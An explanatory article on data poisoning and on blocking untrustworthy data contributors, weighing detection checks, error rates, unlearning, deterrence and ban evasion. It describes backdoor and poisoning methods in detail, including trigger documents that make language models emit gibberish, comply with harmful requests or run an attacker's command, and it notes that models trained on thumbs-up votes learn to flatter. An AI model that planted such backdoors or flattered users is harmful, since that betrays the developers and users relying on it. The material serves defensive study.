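# Blocking data contributors whose submissions fail integrity checks: benefits, mistakes and effects on data diversity

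## What does it mean to block a data source, and what leads to it?

Developers train AI models on records that other people wrote, labelled, photographed or measured. A data source is the person, account, institution, web domain, vendor or published dataset that supplied a record. A source that knowingly provides data, such as an annotator or a hospital, is called a contributor. Blocking a source means deciding to take no further training data from it. Sloppy work and cheating can both lead to a block, but the most serious reason is poisoning, in which someone deliberately creates or alters training records to change how the trained model behaves.

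Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) give a harmless example in *LLM Hypnosis*. They simulated a chatbot user who wanted a language model to treat a made-up animal called the "wag" as real. The user could only type prompts and vote answers up or down. After training on those votes, the model made false statements about wags in contexts far from those the user had voted on, while its general abilities barely changed.

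A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes an early case from 2017 in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Researchers added a small patch to some training images and relabelled them. The trained classifier then assigned any image with the patch to the category the researchers had chosen.

Poisoning differs from more ordinary data problems in its intent. A clinic that records weights in pounds when the dataset expects kilograms is making an honest error. An annotator who half-reads a task and clicks through it is putting in little effort. Someone who pastes in copied or machine-written answers to collect the fee is committing fraud, but probably has no interest in what the model learns. Any of these can harm a model, and a developer looking only at the records may be unable to tell which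 one occurred.

The literature does not clearly separate these causes either. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025), a study of spam filtering in annotation, cites the view that spammers act intentionally and leave repeated patterns as they rush through tasks, but concedes that the boundary between spammers and genuine annotators is complex. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduces Community Alignment, a dataset of people's preferences among chatbot answers, lists pasted feedback and suspected use of AI tools under "active adversarial behavior". This is fraud for pay, and nothing in the description suggests that anyone was trying to steer a model. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance that the US National Security Agency wrote with the FBI and other agencies, offers the rule of thumb that slow drift in a system's data or performance is more likely natural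 and an abrupt shift is more likely an attack, though an attacker could evade this rule by making changes slowly.

### Who counts as the source

*Mendata* (Huang, Gong and Reiter, 2023) describes three roles in making a model. A data contributor supplies records, a data curator collects and cleans them and labels them if necessary, and a model trainer trains the model. One party can be both curator and trainer. The curator can only block identities it can see, and what it can see varies considerably between settings.

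In paid annotation, the blocked source is a worker's account, often held with a platform or vendor that sits between the worker and the developer. Accounts carry a track record. *Personalization and Evaluation of Conversational Information Access* (2026), for example, recruited only workers on the platform Prolific who had a 100% approval rate and at least 1,000 earlier submissions. A blocked worker who opens a new account loses that history and should no longer qualify for such studies. However, AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* documents a black market in accounts at Outlier, CrowdGen, Prolific and similar companies, so the person using an account today may not be the one who earned its rating.

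Federated learning is joint training in which participants keep their data and send only model updates, which a central server combines. Several hospitals might build a diagnostic model this way without sharing patient files. The source is the participant, and the curator's role largely disappears because nobody at the centre can read the records. Whoever runs the server has to judge each hospital by its updates. This is difficult when the data are non-IID (not "independent and identically distributed"), meaning that their distribution differs between contributors. A children's hospital, for example, will send unusual updates because its patients differ from those of the other hospitals. Returning after a block is hard for a hospital that joined under a signed agreement. Where the participants are phones, however, an identity may be just one installation of an app, which is very easy to replace.

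The easiest way to identify the contributor of a crawled web page is by its domain, but the domain's owner often did not write the text. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, detected comments on 3.4% of roughly 182,000 crawled pages. Their simulations indicate that text strangers post in comments can reach a training set, although ordinary curation, which filters for language, length and quality, removes most of the pages containing it. Blocking the domain in such a case would exclude a newspaper because of what its readers posted, and the commenter could move to another site under the same name.

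With purchased and open datasets, the source is a vendor or a publisher. A vendor with a registered company and customers to lose can't easily return under another name, but an anonymous uploader to a public repository can. Some large image datasets involve another party, because the publisher distributes a list of links and users download the images themselves. The NSA guidance warns that some domains on such lists have expired, and anyone who buys one controls what later users download from it. The agencies estimate that buying enough domains to poison a dataset effectively costs roughly $1,000 in many cases, and as little as $60 in some. The publisher has then done nothing wrong, and the party at fault is a domain owner who had no connection with the dataset when the publisher compiled it.

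When the data is user feedback, the source is a user account, and accounts are cheap. Many online platforms ask new users to confirm a phone number by text message, but people can buy these verifications. Over the year to July 2025, the average price of one verification was $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $4.93 in Japan, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*. Those averages cover social media and commercial sites, so they are only a guide to what a blocked chatbot user would pay to open a new account.

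Users have poisoned systems outside the laboratory through their input. NIST lists Microsoft's Tay, a chatbot that the company withdrew in 2016 after less than a day on Twitter, along with attacks on Gmail's spam filter and the malware-scanning service VirusTotal. All three systems kept updating on whatever users sent them. Honest users can also skew a model's behavior. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of running conversational models in production, reports that people tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when they are saying thank you and goodnight, so a model trained directly on the votes learns to flatter. The models' developers use the votes only as an additional score when ranking candidate answers.

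### The checks

An integrity check is any test of submitted data for tampering, fraud or forbidden content.

Developers check paid annotators with questions whose answers they already know. *THAI Speech Emotion Recognition (THAI-SER) corpus* (2025) describes adding two recordings with unmistakable emotions to each set of tasks, plus one duplicate to check whether the annotator answered consistently. The Community Alignment project used attention tests in which only one response was relevant to the prompt. For example, the prompt might ask for a school science essay, and the other responses would be a recipe, a joke and a cruise booking. *Personalization and Evaluation of Conversational Information Access* excluded workers who agreed with experts on fewer than 30% of hidden test items. Many studies report no such checks. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026), a survey of papers that use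 human evaluation of long texts, found that 6% reported filtering their annotators' data and 22% reported any procedure to ensure annotation quality.

When no answer is known in advance, the developer can compare a contributor's answers with those of others who did the same task. This works for counting the cars in a photograph, but it works badly for matters of taste. Annotators for Community Alignment, for example, had instructions to rely solely on their own opinions, so their disagreement was what the project was paying to collect. Developers can also use comparison to check web data. The NSA guidance suggests trusting an image and its caption only when the pair appears on many different sites.

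Statistical outlier tests flag records, or model updates, that sit far from the rest. They rely on poisoned data looking different from honest data, which is often the case. NIST notes that these methods work better when an attacker controls a large share of the data and worse against stealthy attacks. It also cites a finding that backdoors are indistinguishable from naturally occurring features unless the defender makes assumptions about the attack. The Alan Turing Institute's *Data Poisoning Detection* lists high false positive rates on "legitimate but unusual" examples among the limitations of detection, and adds that it is difficult to establish which records are poisoned.

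In a sampled human audit, people read a random selection of the submissions. Auditors for Community Alignment read annotators' written reasons for their choices in more than 1,000 conversations and graded them high, medium or low. How well an audit works depends on the kind of bad data. Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *META-SIFT*, asked people to pick out clean images from a poisoned set. When the attacker had changed labels, people missed many poisoned images but still did far better than the automated methods, several of which did worse than random selection. People did only about as well as chance when the attacker had altered the images slightly and left the labels alone.

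Developers can also measure how data affect a model. They train it with and without a record, or a batch from one source, and reject the data if including them lowers accuracy on a trusted test set. Spam-filter researchers proposed this in 2008. The method suits attacks that reduce a model's overall accuracy. A backdoor doesn't reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs, so a test set without the trigger won't reveal it. Checks that rely on trusted data also fail when that data is less clean than the developer thinks. Zeng and colleagues report a detector that caught 99.95% of poisoned images when its reference set of 100 images was clean, but 3.11% after one poisoned image got into the set.

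Hash and signature checks ignore what the data mean. A cryptographic hash is a short code that software computes from a file, and changing one pixel in an image changes the code. The publisher lists the hash of every file, the downloader recomputes it, and the NSA guidance advises discarding any file that does not match. A digital signature also ties the file to the holder of a secret key. Neither helps much with freshly crawled web pages, which have no original version to compare against.

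Of these checks, only hash and signature checks can prove that a file differs from the one the publisher listed. They do not show who changed it or why, and a website that compressed its pictures to save space would produce the same mismatch as an attacker. A file that was poisoned before the publisher hashed it will also pass, because a match shows only that the file has not changed since then.

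The other checks give grounds for suspicion, not proof. A failed attention test shows that the annotator got an easy question wrong, which a tired person can also do. An outlier may just be an unusual record. Audits come closest to proof when they reveal a pattern that is hard to explain innocently, such as the same meaningless phrase attached to the same wrong label hundreds of times. Even then, someone other than the account holder may have typed it. Attribution, which means establishing which source supplied the poisoned records and whether it did so knowingly, takes further work. Some of that work uses methods that trace a model's bad behaviour back to particular training records.

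### From deleting records to blocking the source

When a source fails an integrity check, the developer can do several things short of blocking it. The mildest is to delete the suspect records and keep taking data from the source. Huang and colleagues point out that detectors also discard clean records flagged in error; their own method keeps suspect images but alters them to resemble trusted ones. A more cautious developer holds all of the source's data for review and doesn't train on it in the meantime. Down-weighting keeps the data but gives it less influence on training, for instance by counting each record as a tenth of one. A pause stops the intake until a set date or until the source meets some condition, whereas a block has no end date and no condition for return. The choice depends on how strong the evidence is and how much harm a mistake would do.

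Community Alignment used several of them in one project. It mainly gave annotators more guidance. During training, it also held back whole groups of 500 annotators until at least 85% of the group's attention tests were correct, which in effect paused careful people along with careless ones. It removed individuals who failed two or more attention tests in training, and in the main phase it also removed those who gave two or more low-quality justifications. In total, the project removed more than 350 annotators, and 3,603 people contributed to the collection. Few, if any, of those removals involved poisoning as defined here.

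### Reading a check's error rates

Three measures describe how well a check separates poisoners from other contributors. The example below uses invented numbers: 1,000 contributors, 20 of whom poison their data, and a check that flags contributors for blocking.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoners | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Honest contributors | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

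A false positive is an honest contributor whom the check flags. Here the check flags 49 of 980 honest contributors, a false positive rate of 5%. Recall is the share of poisoners that the check catches, here 18 of 20, or 90%. Precision is the share of flagged contributors who are poisoners, here 18 of 67, or about 27%.

When poisoners are rare, even a check that seems accurate can lead mostly to false blocks, meaning blocks on sources that poisoned nothing. Suppose 20 of 1,000 contributors are poisoners, and a check has 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate. If the developer blocks everyone it flags, nearly three in four blocks will be false. If 200 of the 1,000 are poisoners, the same check will flag 180 poisoners and 40 honest contributors, for a precision of 82%. Researchers who test a defence usually choose the share of poisoners themselves, and a precision figure means little to a developer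 who does not know that share. Precision can also refer to the records a check keeps. Zeng and colleagues use it to mean the share of records marked clean that are clean, because they aim to assemble a trustworthy dataset rather than catch poisoners.

The share of honest records that a check wrongly flags can differ from the share of honest contributors who are wrongly blocked. For example, a check might wrongly flag 1% of honest records, and a rule might block any contributor with two flagged records. An honest contributor who submits 200 records can expect two false flags on average and, if the errors are independent, has about a 60% chance of being blocked. For someone who submits ten records, the chance is below half a percent. Among honest contributors, such a rule is therefore most likely to block those who submit the most records.

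## What does blocking a source achieve that deleting its bad records does not?

Blocking a source keeps out even the poisoned records that the developer would have missed, whereas deleting its bad records removes only the ones the developer finds.

Suppose a source sends 400 poisoned records a month, mixed in with ordinary ones, and the developer's filter catches 90% of them. Each month the developer deletes 360 and unknowingly trains on the other 40. After seven months, 280 poisoned records have got through, whereas blocking the source after the first month would have kept the total at 40.

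A better filter would reduce both numbers, but the block would still cut the total by a factor of seven. If the filter caught 99% of bad records, for example, 28 would get through without the block and four with it. To match the block by improving the filter alone, the developer would have to raise its recall from 90% to about 98.6%, or higher if the source kept sending for more than seven months.

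These figures assume that the developer has identified the right source and that the poisoner does not return under another name, and neither is certain. They also assume that the filter misses the same share of bad records every month. A poisoner who works out what the filter misses can send more of it, which makes deletion less effective over time and blocking more useful. But a developer who blocks a source also loses any honest records it would have sent.

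### Why a small remainder matters

Forty records, or even 280, may seem negligible in a dataset of millions. Earlier studies of pretraining, the first and largest stage of a language model's training, assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the text. If so, an attacker would need more poisoned text as datasets grow, which makes attacks on the largest models look impractical.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The larger models were generally trained on more text. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each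 document contained a snippet of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then random gibberish. The documents were intended to create a backdoor that made a model start producing gibberish when the trigger appeared in its input.

The backdoor did not work with 100 poisoned documents, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. In the 13-billion-parameter models, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

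The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the later and much smaller stage of training that shapes how a model responds to users. Here the backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. A given number of poisoned examples worked about as well among 100,000 clean examples as among 1,000.

The pretraining result is for a simple behaviour, producing gibberish, and more complex behaviours may take more poisoned data. The researchers did not test whether their pretraining backdoors survive the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

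Later work supports the idea that the number of poisoned examples matters, though not the figure of 250. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs on a four-billion-parameter model, with a backdoor that affects tool calls, the commands an AI agent sends to other software. Fewer than 750 poisoned examples never produced a reliable backdoor, even when they made up almost half of the training data. Attacks commonly succeeded from about 1,000 examples. Near the boundary, the outcome depended on chance differences between training runs.

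Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether a backdoor planted during pretraining survives later training on clean data. They trained models of up to four billion parameters and turned them into agents that run commands on a user's computer. Poisoned documents made up 0.1% of the pretraining text and stated, in ordinary prose, that file paths containing the word "anthropic" call for a command that downloads and runs the attacker's program. The three later training stages used only clean data but did almost nothing to remove the backdoor. The researchers gave the largest agent requests containing such a path, with 32 attempts at each, and for 92.7% of the requests it issued the attacker's command at least once. On ordinary tasks, the poisoned models performed as well as clean ones.

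The attack was much weaker when the trigger was an odd string of punctuation planted in text the agent read. It weakened further with less poison. In a single training run with 2,500 poisoned documents, one two-hundredth of the amount in the main experiments, the agent issued the command for 1.4% of requests. An attacker who can try many times against many users might still find that useful. But 2,500 documents is ten times what the gibberish backdoor needed, and the effect was far weaker. All the models in this study trained on the same amount of text, so the results don't show whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the training data matters for this kind of behaviour.

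How much a block achieves therefore depends on what the attacker is trying to teach the model. In the example above, 40 missed records a month reach 250 during the seventh month but take just over two years to reach 1,000. The developer usually doesn't know the attacker's aim, and so doesn't know how much time is left. This is a reason to block early when the evidence against a source is good, and it is also why Hu and colleagues conclude that filters would need near-perfect recall.

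Blocking a source helps most when that source supplies much of the poisoned data, and does little against an attacker who spreads it across many sources. Graf and colleagues estimate that a comment planted on a web page has about a 0.13% chance of ending up in a training set. At that rate, an attacker would need to comment on roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the set, which the researchers consider feasible with automated commenting. If those pages belong to thousands of sites, blocking any one site will remove almost none of the poisoned data.

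### How much poison filters miss

A 90% catch rate is optimistic for some kinds of poison. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (Furukawa and Oprea, 2026) examines an attack on models fine-tuned on questions and answers from the public. The attacker tries to steal other contributors' questions by submitting examples in which a user asks for a question on a named topic, such as matrices, and the reply supplies one. The fine-tuned model learns to respond to such requests with questions, some of which come from other people's submissions. In one 14-billion-parameter model, 100 poisoned examples raised the share of training questions that the attacker could recover nearly word for word from 2.4% to 8.4%.

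The researchers then mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 benign ones and tried four detectors. Three, CVDD, DATE and SIK, look for text that differs statistically from the rest. The fourth is a language model that judges whether each example is relevant, safe and suitable for training. The researchers ran the statistical detectors on the prompts alone, on the responses alone and on both together.

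CVDD achieved the best F1 score, 0.378, when it checked the responses alone. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and a perfect detector scores 1. CVDD found 38.8% of the poisoned examples, and about 63% of the examples it flagged were benign. The language-model judge found only 4.1% of the poisoned examples, and half of the ten combinations of detector and text found none. The researchers also gave the statistical detectors an advantage by setting them to flag 2% of the examples, roughly the share that was poisoned, which a developer would have to guess.

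The table applies different levels of recall to the source that sends 400 poisoned records a month. The last row uses roughly the recall that CVDD achieved.

| Filter's recall | Missed each month | Missed after seven months, no block | Missed with a block after the first month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 4 | 28 | 4 |
| 90% | 40 | 280 | 40 |
| 39% | 244 | 1,708 | 244 |

With the weakest filter, blocking the source promptly still leaves 244 poisoned records from the first month, about as many as the gibberish backdoor required. The developer can remove them by also discarding everything the source has already sent, including the records that passed the filter. A record-level filter's results alone don't justify discarding records that passed, so the developer has to treat the flagged records as evidence about the source, and therefore about its other records.

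### Judging records by their source

The detectors that Furukawa and Oprea tried scored each example separately. One request for a question about matrices looks innocent, but fifty in the same form from a single account might look suspicious. A developer can notice this pattern only by tracking which account sent each request.

In 2017 Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues proposed, in *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, what they believed was the first poisoning filter to use provenance, or information about where a record came from. Their method groups records by a feature of their origin that an attacker can't easily fake, such as the sensor that took a reading or the account that posted a message. The developer then trains the model with and without each group, as spam-filter researchers had done with single records, and discards any group that lowers accuracy on trusted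 records.

A single poisoned record usually changes a model too little to measure, but the combined effect of a source's poisoned records is easier to see. Grouping records by source also saves work, because the developer retrains once per source instead of once per record.

In one simulation, each device contributed ten records and attackers controlled 20% of the devices. Without a defence, the model's accuracy was 50%, no better than guessing between the two possible answers. Testing records individually raised accuracy to only 51%, while testing them by device raised it to 75%. A model trained on the honest records alone reached 90%.

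The method could also lower accuracy. When each device contributed 50 records and attackers controlled only 10% of the devices, accuracy was 83% with the provenance defence and 86% with no defence. Baracaldo and colleagues warn that false positives do more harm when each one discards a large group of records, and the same applies to blocking a large contributor.

They also described a version for developers who have no trusted records. The developer splits the data at random into a training half and an evaluation half, and tests each source only on records from other sources. In their small worked example, when they removed a poisoned source from the training half but left its records in the evaluation half, accuracy appeared to fall from 82% to 78%, so the source looked useful. Accuracy rose to 93% when they removed it from both halves. Without provenance, the developer would not know which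 evaluation records to leave out.

The 2017 method is designed to stop attackers who want to ruin a model's overall accuracy and, like other accuracy tests, would probably miss a backdoor. *Contributor-Aware Defenses Against Adversarial Backdoor Attacks* (Dawson, Umer and Polikar, 2022) describes contributor-aware training, a defence against backdoors in which the developer trains a separate image classifier for each contributor. Each classifier learns from its own contributor's labelled images and from everyone else's images with the labels removed, so a false label can affect only one classifier. The classifiers then vote on each new image.

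The researchers tested this with five contributors, of whom one, two or three were attackers. Each attacker supplied 10% of the data and put a trigger and a false label on all its images. With one attacker, an ordinary classifier for German traffic signs got fewer than 1% of the triggered images right, while the voting classifiers got 97.6% right. Their accuracy stayed at about 97% with three attackers. The three attackers failed because each used a different trigger, which fooled only one of the five classifiers. If they had agreed on a trigger and a false label, they could have outvoted the other two contributors.

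Contributor-aware training keeps all the images and works without identifying or blocking anyone. However, it needs more computation as the number of contributors grows. For a project the size of Community Alignment, either this method or the one from 2017 would involve training thousands of models. Contributor-aware training also needs labels that the developer can separate from the data, and most web text has no such labels.

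More recently, Hu and colleagues have argued that language model developers should treat the origin of pretraining text as part of an agent's security. They suggest favouring trusted sources and giving less weight to anonymous web text, but they don't test either measure. They consider it more practical to check an agent's commands before running them, since no developer can guarantee clean data.

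There is also a theoretical reason to keep track of sources. Earlier theorists had proved that no learning method, however much data it has, can fully overcome an attacker who can corrupt a fixed share of the records in a single dataset. In *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning*, Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues (2020) considered an attacker who can instead corrupt everything from a fixed share of the sources. They proved that if this share is below half, a method exists whose error approaches the lowest achievable as each source supplies more data. The method does not need to know in advance which sources are corrupt.

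The intuition is that large honest datasets drawn from the same population resemble one another, so a corrupted source must either resemble them too and do little damage, or stand out. This works only if the records are grouped by source. The same researchers proved that applying a robust training procedure to the merged data does not give the same protection.

Their limit on the extra error has two parts. One part shrinks as the total amount of honest data grows. The other is proportional to the share of corrupted sources, and for a given share it shrinks only as each source supplies more data. Removing a corrupted source lowers that share, while removing an honest one by mistake raises it. Recruiting thousands of contributors who each send a handful of records may not help, because so few records are little to judge a contributor by.

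The theorem assumes that every honest source draws its data from the same distribution. This assumption fails for hospitals with different patients and annotators with different tastes. Konstantinov and colleagues cite an earlier result showing that when sources' inputs differ in this way, a learner can still build a good model for each source but cannot reliably build one shared model for all of them. The theorem also requires that fewer than half of the sources be corrupt, but one person who can open many accounts could exceed that limit.

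### What a block leaves in place

A block changes only what the developer collects from then on. The source's earlier records stay in the dataset until someone removes them, and models already trained on those records remain unchanged.

The most reliable remedy is to remove the records and train a new model from scratch, but this is also the most expensive and may be impractical for a large model. A developer who saved a copy of the model from before the source's first submission can restart training from that copy, which may save much of the cost.

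Retraining works only if the developer removes all of the corrupted records. In *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*, Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025) studied cases in which the developer has found only some of them. Retraining on the remaining data brings the problem back, most strongly when the corrupted records share a pattern. With a backdoor, a few remaining examples can be enough to teach the model to respond to the trigger wherever it appears.

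Poisoned records that the checks miss give the developer another reason to act on the whole source. After seven months in the original example, the developer has deleted 2,520 poisoned records and missed 280. If the developer retrains on the filtered dataset, the new model will learn from those 280. Deleting everything the source sent removes them too, but any poison the attacker sent through other accounts will remain.

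Machine unlearning is meant to take less computation than retraining the model from scratch. The developer adjusts the existing model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain records. Some methods continue training on the remaining data, while others make the model less likely to give the answers it learned from the unwanted records.

Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested eight unlearning methods on image classifiers and language models. They made the task easier than it would be in practice by giving each method a complete list of the poisoned records. Some attacks lowered overall accuracy. Others made the model misclassify a chosen image, or give the attacker's preferred answer whenever a prompt contained a trigger word. No method undid all the attacks, and a method that worked on one task could fail on another.

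The team also devised a test for influence that does not show up in a model's behaviour. They added faint random noise to some training images and recorded it. The noise barely affected the model's accuracy but left a measurable trace in how the model responded to small changes in those images. Successful unlearning should have erased the trace. Pawelczyk and colleagues concluded that unlearning currently offers limited benefit over retraining and warned that weak tests could give developers false confidence.

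Later studies report some progress, mostly on image classifiers. *MUBox* (2025), which also assumed that the developer had identified the poisoned data, found that success varied considerably with the type and setting of the attack. One method preserved the model's accuracy when unlearning 2,500 mislabelled images but not when unlearning 5,000.

*Subtract the Corruption* (2025) describes a method that works without the original training data, so a developer who has already deleted that data could still use it. In tests on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, the method reduced a trigger's success rate from 100% to about 2%. Accuracy on ordinary images fell from about 95% to between 78% and 91%, depending on the setting. Models trained without the corruption were about 96% accurate, and the trigger never worked on them.

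Incomplete detection remains the harder problem. According to *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026), existing methods deteriorate quickly when the developer has identified less than 80% of the manipulated records. A filter that catches 39% falls far short of that. Schoepf and colleagues designed a method for this situation. It adds new neurons to the trained network, steers the effect of the corrupted records into them, and then removes or deactivates those neurons. The method performed well on several kinds of corruption when the developer had found between 10% and 100% of the corrupted records. The tests used small image classifiers, so they provide little evidence of whether the method would work on a large language model.

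For now, unlearning is better for limiting the damage until the next full training run than for replacing that run. Further training on clean data may also help in the meantime. It helped with the language-switching backdoor, but the clean training that Hu and colleagues used barely affected their strongest backdoor. A developer who keeps a suspect model in use can restrict what it does, such as by running its commands in an isolated environment or requiring a person to approve the risky ones.

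## Does the prospect of a block deter repeat poisoning?

Blocking prevents an account from submitting anything more. It may also deter people who could still submit poisoned records, if keeping their account is worth more to them than the poisoning. The earlier example of a source sending 400 poisoned records a month relied on prevention alone. Whether a blocked poisoner returns under another name depends largely on deterrence.

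None of the studies below measured deterrence of data poisoning. They follow people whom Wikipedia, Roblox and other platforms punished for other misconduct, so applying their results to poisoners takes some guesswork. Measuring deterrence of poisoners directly would be difficult. If a developer finds fewer poisoned records after announcing a blocking policy, it can't tell from its own checks whether poisoners gave up or learned to hide their records better.

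### What one account is worth to a poisoner

Suppose a poisoner sends records in batches, and the developer detects each poisoned batch with probability d and blocks the poisoner at the first detection. On average, the poisoner sends 1/d batches. The developer catches the last one, so an average of (1 − d)/d batches get through. With d = 0.2, the poisoner sends five batches on average, and four get through.

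Suppose each batch from a poisoner has a probability d of being caught, which gets the account blocked, and each successful batch is worth v to the poisoner. A new account is then worth v(1 − d)/d on average, and blocking deters the poisoner only if a new account costs more than that. If d = 0.2, the account must cost more than four successful batches are worth.

The table shows how much a batch must be worth for opening another account to be profitable. The first two account prices are the average costs of a phone verification in the United States and Japan, taken from the University of Cambridge's survey, and the third is invented.

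| Chance of detecting a batch (d) | Batches through per account | Account costs $0.26 | Account costs $4.93 | Account costs $100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 19 | $0.01 | $0.26 | $5.26 |
| 0.2 | 4 | $0.07 | $1.23 | $25 |
| 0.5 | 1 | $0.26 | $4.93 | $100 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | $1.04 | $19.72 | $400 |

Raising d from 0.2 to 0.5, or from 0.5 to 0.8, deters as much as quadrupling the price of an account. But when accounts cost a few cents, even good detection deters only people who care very little about the result. For example, an attacker might use batches of ten to submit the 250 documents that were enough for Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor. With d = 0.2, the developer would block about six accounts before the 25th batch got through, and replacing them at $0.26 each would cost less than two dollars.

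The attacker does worse if the developer also discards everything a blocked account has already sent, because an account is then useful only if it is never blocked. With d = 0.2, the attacker's best plan is to abandon each account after four or five batches, before a check catches it. This gets about 1.6 batches through per account instead of four, provided the developer discards the blocked accounts' data before training on it.

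Highly rated annotators and established vendors would lose much more than the price of an account if they were blocked, so even a modest chance of detection may deter them. But blocking a newspaper's website can't deter a stranger who plants text in its comment section, because the stranger loses nothing.

### Why cheap identities make newcomers suspect

People who can freely change their names can escape a bad reputation. Friedman and Resnick (2001) used a repeated game in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* to work out what a community can do about this. In each round, players meet in random pairs and choose whether to cooperate or cheat. Two cooperators earn one point each and two cheats earn nothing. A cheat who meets a cooperator earns two points, and the cooperator loses one. After each round, some players leave and newcomers replace them. Everyone can look up how each name has behaved,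 but not who is using it.

Cooperation is easy to sustain when players have permanent names. They cooperate with newcomers and with anyone who behaved properly in the last round, and they cheat anyone who didn't. If new names are free, a player can cheat, take a new name and again receive the cooperation given to newcomers. The players could all threaten to stop cooperating permanently as soon as anyone cheats, but then one malicious player, or one person who hits the wrong key, would end cooperation for everybody.

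A sturdier solution is for veterans to cheat newcomers some of the time and for newcomers to put up with it. A veteran in good standing then has no reason to start again as a newcomer. Friedman and Resnick proved that, in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes, no other equilibrium produces significantly more cooperation. This treatment of newcomers lowers each player's lifetime score by about half a point. If a tenth of the players leave every round, that is about 5% of what full cooperation would have earned.

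Honest newcomers bear most of this cost. A developer charges similar dues when it refuses to train on a new contributor's first batches, or pays for them only after a long audit. Suppose a batch is worth $5 to a poisoner and d is 0.2, so that a new account is worth $20. To deter the poisoner, the dues must cost every newcomer at least $20 in wasted or unpaid work. If 20 of every 1,000 newcomers are poisoners, the 980 honest ones will bear $19,600 of the $20,000 total.

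Requiring new accounts to earn trust through time or work also deters poisoners much less when they can buy accounts that have already done so. One proposal for Reddit would require accounts to be at least a year old, but markets in aged accounts already exist, according to PPC Land's *Reddit profile privacy feature enables bot farms to conceal spam operations*. AlgorithmWatch documented a black market in annotators' accounts, which causes the same problem for developers who rely on approval ratings. The poisoner then only has to pay the market price of an established account, which may be a much smaller burden than building one.

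### Making identities more expensive

The simplest way to discourage people from creating new identities is to charge an entry fee. A large enough fee would let a community trust its newcomers, but Friedman and Resnick show that no single fee suits people of different means. In their example, losing a given sum hurts wealthy players a hundredth as much as poor ones, so a fee high enough to stop the wealthy from cheating and registering again would keep the poor out.

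They also mention a bond, which a player forfeits for misbehaving, but this needs a central authority to decide who misbehaved. An annotation platform already makes such decisions, so this is less of an obstacle there. However, an honest person blocked by mistake would then lose their bond as well as their work.

Friedman and Resnick propose a once-in-a-lifetime identifier. An intermediary checks who a person is and certifies one pseudonym for them in each community. It does this with a blind signature, a cryptographic method for certifying the pseudonym without seeing it. People can still join without a certificate, but others have reason to distrust them. A blocked poisoner could not get a second certificate without using someone else's identity, and honest people would not have to pay a fee or reveal their names to the community.

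Another approach is to limit how much each person can submit. *TrollThrottle* (Esiyok, Hanzlik and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that caps the number of comments a verified person can post each day across all participating websites, while letting them use a different name every time. If the cap is τ comments, an attacker who wants to post n comments in a day needs n/τ identities, rounded up, and would have to hire, bribe or steal them.

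The cap doesn't depend on detection, so it also works against poisons that filters miss. With a limit of 20 comments a day, one person would need 26 years to comment on the roughly 190,000 pages in Graf and colleagues' estimate. The attacker could still use websites that had not joined the scheme, so the cap would protect training data only if a large part of the web took part or if developers favoured the sites that did. Esiyok and colleagues estimate that the extra computing for a day of Reddit comments (about 4.9 million) would cost $3.60, not including the work of verifying people's identities. They also acknowledge that the cap restricts honest people who post a lot.

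Makridis (2026), in *Verified pseudonymity as governance technology*, combines private identity checks with non-transferable credentials for good standing. If this worked as intended, a poisoner could no longer buy a reputation, although someone might still lend or rent out their whole account. These schemes were all designed for online communities, and annotation platforms may find them easier to adopt than developers who crawl the open web would.

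### How quickly banned people return

Niverthi, Verma and Kumar (2022), in *Characterizing, Detecting, and Predicting Online Ban Evasion*, examined 8,551 cases in which Wikipedia banned an account, its owner opened another, and Wikipedia banned that one too. The median gap between the first ban and the new account was about four days and 20 hours.

The second account lasted a median of three and a half days and made six edits, compared with 18 days and 15 edits for the first. But 31.8% of the new accounts lasted longer than the old ones. Many owners also returned more than once. The 8,551 cases include only the first return by each person or organisation. Counting later ones, the researchers found 32,661 returns, an average of 3.8 per owner, though a small number of very persistent owners may account for many of them.

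These figures don't measure what share of banned people return, because the study covers only evaders whom moderators caught and leaves out people who came back and behaved well. The number who returned unnoticed could be large. Niverthi and colleagues cite a 2020 Reddit statement that its moderators identify only 10% of evaders.

A developer who can recognise returning poisoners will catch their later accounts sooner, which raises d in the model. Niverthi and colleagues trained a classifier to spot ban evaders from signs such as overlap in the pages edited and similarities in writing. After a new account's first three edits, the classifier ranked an evader as more suspicious than an ordinary newcomer about 85% of the time. Given a known evader and about 50 possible earlier accounts, it ranked the right one in its top five in 99% of cases.

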